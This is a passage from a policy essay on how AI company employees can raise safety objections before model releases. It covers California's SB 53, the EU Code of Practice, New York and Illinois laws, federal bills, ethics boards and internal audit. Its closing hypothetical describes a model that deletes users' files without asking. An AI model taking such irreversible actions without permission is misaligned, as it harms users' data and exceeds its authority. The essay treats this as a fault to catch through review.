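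The timetable also suits investigations better than launches. If a covered employee reported on 1 October that a model due out on the 15th could help someone make a biological weapon, the company could send its first update at the end of October, tell its directors in December, and still meet both deadlines. The employee could go to California's Attorney General immediately, but the Institute for Law & AI notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene unless somebody has broken the law.

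SB 53 is much stronger on retaliation. An employee who sues over a dismissal, for example, must first show that a protected report more likely than not contributed to it. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. This matters when an employer has mixed motives, as OpenAI may have had when it dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026. A court can also order a temporary remedy during the case, and must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other employees.

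But the law protects reports only to certain people, including managers with authority over the employee, the Attorney General and federal authorities. It doesn't explicitly protect a warning to the public or a conversation with an outside researcher. Companies are also free to try to identify who made an anonymous report. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, compared with up to $1 million when a large developer breaks its own safety framework. An employee who wins a lawsuit can also receive damages.

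*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a dismissal that shows why these limits matter. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky launch and raising concerns about children. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections played no part. The higher standard of proof would help someone in her position only if the law protected the original report. Concerns about child safety would probably fall outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, so to be protected she would have needed to report a breach of some other law.

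California's general whistleblower law protects any employee, including those outside the covered group, who reports a breach of the law to the authorities or to a manager, and this now includes breaches of SB 53. Since SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, an engineer who knows that a company's published safety report hides a bad test result can tell the Attorney General. The engineer cannot use this protection to argue that an honestly reported risk is too high.

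### Europe, New York and Illinois

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, a company following the Code should proceed with a release only when all systemic risks, roughly those that could cause large-scale harm, are at acceptable levels. This criterion could block a release over any systemic risk, but the company defines what is acceptable, so its executives keep much of the discretion that a fixed criterion is meant to remove.

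Measure 8.3 of the Code's safety chapter, published by the European Commission (2025), asks companies to promote a "healthy risk culture". According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the Commission's examples include giving staff enough independence to assess risks without bias and having reporting channels that people use and the company responds to appropriately. Companies can also regularly tell employees about whistleblower protection and let them challenge decisions internally. Letting employees challenge decisions comes closest to giving them a say in releases, but a company could treat thanking the challenger as an "appropriate" response and go ahead with the release. Frequent use of a reporting channel is also weak evidence that it works, since people may keep reporting problems because nobody fixes them.

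New York's general whistleblower law protects more people and more kinds of warning than California's. It covers contractors and protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even when nobody has broken the law. According to the Institute for Law & AI, significant harm to a single person is enough. A contractor who warns that a chatbot may persuade someone to stop taking medication therefore has a better claim to protection in New York. The state's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will add duties for developers, and employees can report breaches of them.

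Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act closely follows California's SB 53. Its whistleblower duties begin on 1 January 2027, but large developers have until 2028 to meet its requirements for safety frameworks and audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). An earlier text of the bill from the Illinois General Assembly defines covered employees in almost the same words as SB 53. McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight* adds that developers must create confidential reporting channels and tell employees their rights, by displaying a notice or sending one every year. From 2028, independent auditors will examine large developers annually. They could find out whether a company kept its promises to staff, though usually after the releases in question.

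| Rule | Who can use it | What the company must do | Staff power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53's internal process | Employees who deal with critical safety risks | Send monthly updates and inform directors quarterly | None |
| California's general whistleblower law | All employees | Not retaliate for reports of lawbreaking | None |
| New York's general whistleblower law | Employees and contractors | Not retaliate for reports of lawbreaking or public danger | None |
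| Illinois's AI law | Employees who deal with critical safety risks | Provide a confidential channel and not retaliate | None |
| The EU Code's risk-culture measure | Staff of companies that sign | Encourage open challenge and respond to reports | None |

These rules can still affect a release indirectly. If an employee shows that a company is about to break its published framework, executives may prefer a delay to a penalty and bad publicity. The employee's influence depends on the framework, so the company can remove it by rewriting the relevant promise. SB 53 allows this if the company publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

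### Whether federal law has replaced the state rules

Federal legislation had not displaced the state laws by early December 2026. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported on 2 December that there was still no comprehensive federal law. President Trump had signed an executive order in December 2025 that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The White House released a framework in March 2026, and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal rules override some conflicting state laws. *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) explains that none of these is a statute.

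The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Those areas do not include whistleblower protection, but SB 53 protects employees who report breaches of its transparency and incident rules. If federal law replaced those rules, employees would have fewer breaches to report.

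Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two main authors, proposed changes in November that would let stricter state laws survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to them. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, which makes her version more likely to advance, though the president could veto it.

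### Proposals that go further

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not protect them because many of the risks they feared were not illegal. One signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

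The letter asked companies to commit to four things: not enforcing agreements that bar criticism over risks; setting up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body; supporting open criticism; and not punishing employees who publicly disclose confidential information about risks after other routes have failed. SB 53 has since made part of the second commitment compulsory for large developers, but the fourth still goes well beyond what the law protects. All four concern speech, so a company could honour them fully and still launch a model that everyone who spoke had opposed.

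The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill in the US Senate, would extend protection to reports of any substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security. Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the need for this with the Hugging Face breach. If an OpenAI employee had foreseen the breach and warned the government, it is unclear whether current law would have protected them. Under the bill, the employee would not have needed to identify a broken law or predict 50 deaths. The bill's sponsor tried to pass it by unanimous consent in September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

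A Utah bill that would have let whistleblowers at AI developers sue died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill's author plans to reintroduce it.

*How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (2023), by the AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett with Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier, sets out the choices a company faces when it creates a board to reduce risks from its AI. These cover the board's responsibilities, legal structure, members and resources, and whether its decisions bind management. The last choice matters most for a release. A board that only advises could still be useful if it saw every staff objection, but management could overrule it, as Thiokol's senior managers overruled their engineers in 1986 after hearing their objections to the Challenger launch.

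Schuett's *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) proposes a team independent of senior management that reports directly to the board. Internal auditors check whether a company's ways of managing risk work, and they could also receive reports from whistleblowers. An auditor wouldn't normally decide whether a model is safe, but could discover that managers had left reviewers' conclusions out of a briefing, as may have happened with Bard. Schuett acknowledges that internal audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that it depends on auditors being able to recognise bad practice.

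OpenAI and Anthropic promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. These evaluators could provide much of the independent route employees need for raising concerns, because an employee could show them a problem without contacting a journalist or regulator. Unlike most investigators, they would also be present before a launch. But access alone does not give evaluators the power to delay a release, and OpenAI's first agreements limit what they can publish from conversations with staff. Employees also need to know in advance which conversations with evaluators the company permits.

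The FRONTIER Act would give the government some of the power that evaluators lack. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Staff warnings could then reach an official with authority to act on them. This would help only with extreme dangers, and the official would depend on the company or its employees for most of the evidence.

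In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that about 300 of Google DeepMind's London staff were seeking to join the Communication Workers Union, partly to challenge the company's sales to defence organisations. A union can negotiate with management as well as report concerns, and its members can threaten to strike. But British law can force an unwilling employer to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays. It would not require DeepMind to negotiate over military customers or release dates, so the union would need enough strength to bring the company to the table on those issues.

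### Objections to giving staff more power

An AI company's employees are unelected and are not typical of the people a model affects. They tend to be well paid, technically trained and concentrated in a few cities. This is a good argument against a staff veto over releases with large social effects, but a weaker one against a duty to reply to staff, because executives are also unelected and would still make the decision. Concern about democratic control supports giving an elected government the power to stop a dangerous release, and officials would need employees to tell them when to use it.

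Staff may also be mistaken or self-interested. Safety researchers may overestimate the danger they study, and employees with shares may underestimate it. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, 95 of the testers' 115 warnings were false alarms. Cancelling a launch after every warning would therefore be very wasteful, but a short hold would lose much less. If a two-week delay loses a fifth of the gain from a launch, a one-week hold might lose a tenth. Holding all 115 flagged models for a week would then lose about 1% of the gain from 1,000 launches. If staff objected to every launch, the loss would be 10%, so the company would need some way to dismiss frivolous objections quickly.

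The objection about delay is harder to answer when a release would help people. A model that finds security flaws may let hospitals fix them before criminals use them, and a week's hold would delay those fixes. Keith reported that Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, argued at a December panel that inconsistent state rules could be particularly costly for smaller companies. SB 53 partly avoids this problem by applying its internal process requirement only to developers with high revenue. A dissent rule could also have a deadline, after which the launch could proceed unless a reviewer had found a specific reason to extend the hold. This would keep useful releases from being delayed indefinitely, but managers could win some disputes by waiting for the deadline to pass.

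Telling more employees about test results and launch plans increases the risk of leaks, a particular concern when the results explain how to misuse a model. Companies can limit the most sensitive details to assigned reviewers and give others a summary. A trusted internal route may also reduce leaks by people who would otherwise go to the press, but nobody has measured whether this would outweigh the added risk. California exempts employees' reports to the Attorney General from its public-records law, which limits their exposure.

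A veto would give power to employees who don't share the directors' legal responsibility for the company. A lawsuit over the consequences would name the company or its directors, not the review panel. This is probably the strongest argument for leaving the final decision where it is. It is also an argument for making sure that directors hear objections, since they can't take responsibility for a risk that nobody reported to them. Ignoring a written warning might embarrass them in court, which would give them a reason to take it seriously but would also give the company's lawyers a reason to discourage staff from writing things down.

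### One release under the five conditions

Imagine again the nine employees whose new model sometimes deletes users' files without asking. Their company wants to launch on Thursday the 22nd but has not announced the date. In the spring it set a blocking criterion, under which it will not release a model that takes an irreversible action without permission in more than one session in 1,000. (The numbers are invented.)

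The panel receives the model on the 1st. By the 8th its members have run 200 sessions, and the model has deleted files in three of them. If the true rate were one in 1,000 sessions, the chance of three or more deletions would be only about 0.1%. One tester files an objection, and the launch goes on hold.

The product manager has five working days to reply. On the 15th he writes that all three deletions happened when the model was connected to cloud storage, which few customers use, and proposes launching with an on-screen warning. The tester answers that those customers could lose years of work. On the 16th she takes the dispute to the head of safety review, who reports to a committee of the board and earns no bonus for launching on time.

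The head of safety review runs 3,000 sessions with the storage connection switched off and finds no deletions. If the rate were still one in 1,000, there would be only about a 5% chance of finding none. On the 21st the chief executive approves a version without the storage connection, and the company launches it the next day. The written record contains the original plan, the objection and the change, so there is good evidence that staff narrowed the release.

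Each condition affected the result. If the panel had received the model on the 20th, it might not have found the fault before the launch. If the manager had not needed to reply, the tester might never have learned about the storage connection and might have asked for a cancellation that executives would refuse. Without the criterion, his on-screen warning could have been enough. Without an independent reviewer, he would have judged his own answer. If he had also written the tester's performance review, she might not have objected.

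Current law would require almost none of this procedure. The risk of deleted files would be very unlikely to meet California's definition of catastrophic risk, so the company would have adopted the procedure by choice and could abandon it.

Even the full procedure is weak if the criterion can be waived. Suppose the chief executive had wanted to waive it and keep the storage connection. If the rules let him do so alone, the criterion would have been little more than advice. If the directors had to approve the waiver in writing, he would have had to show them the three deletions and the tester's objection. The directors could still have approved it, and the tester would have received a full answer without changing the release.
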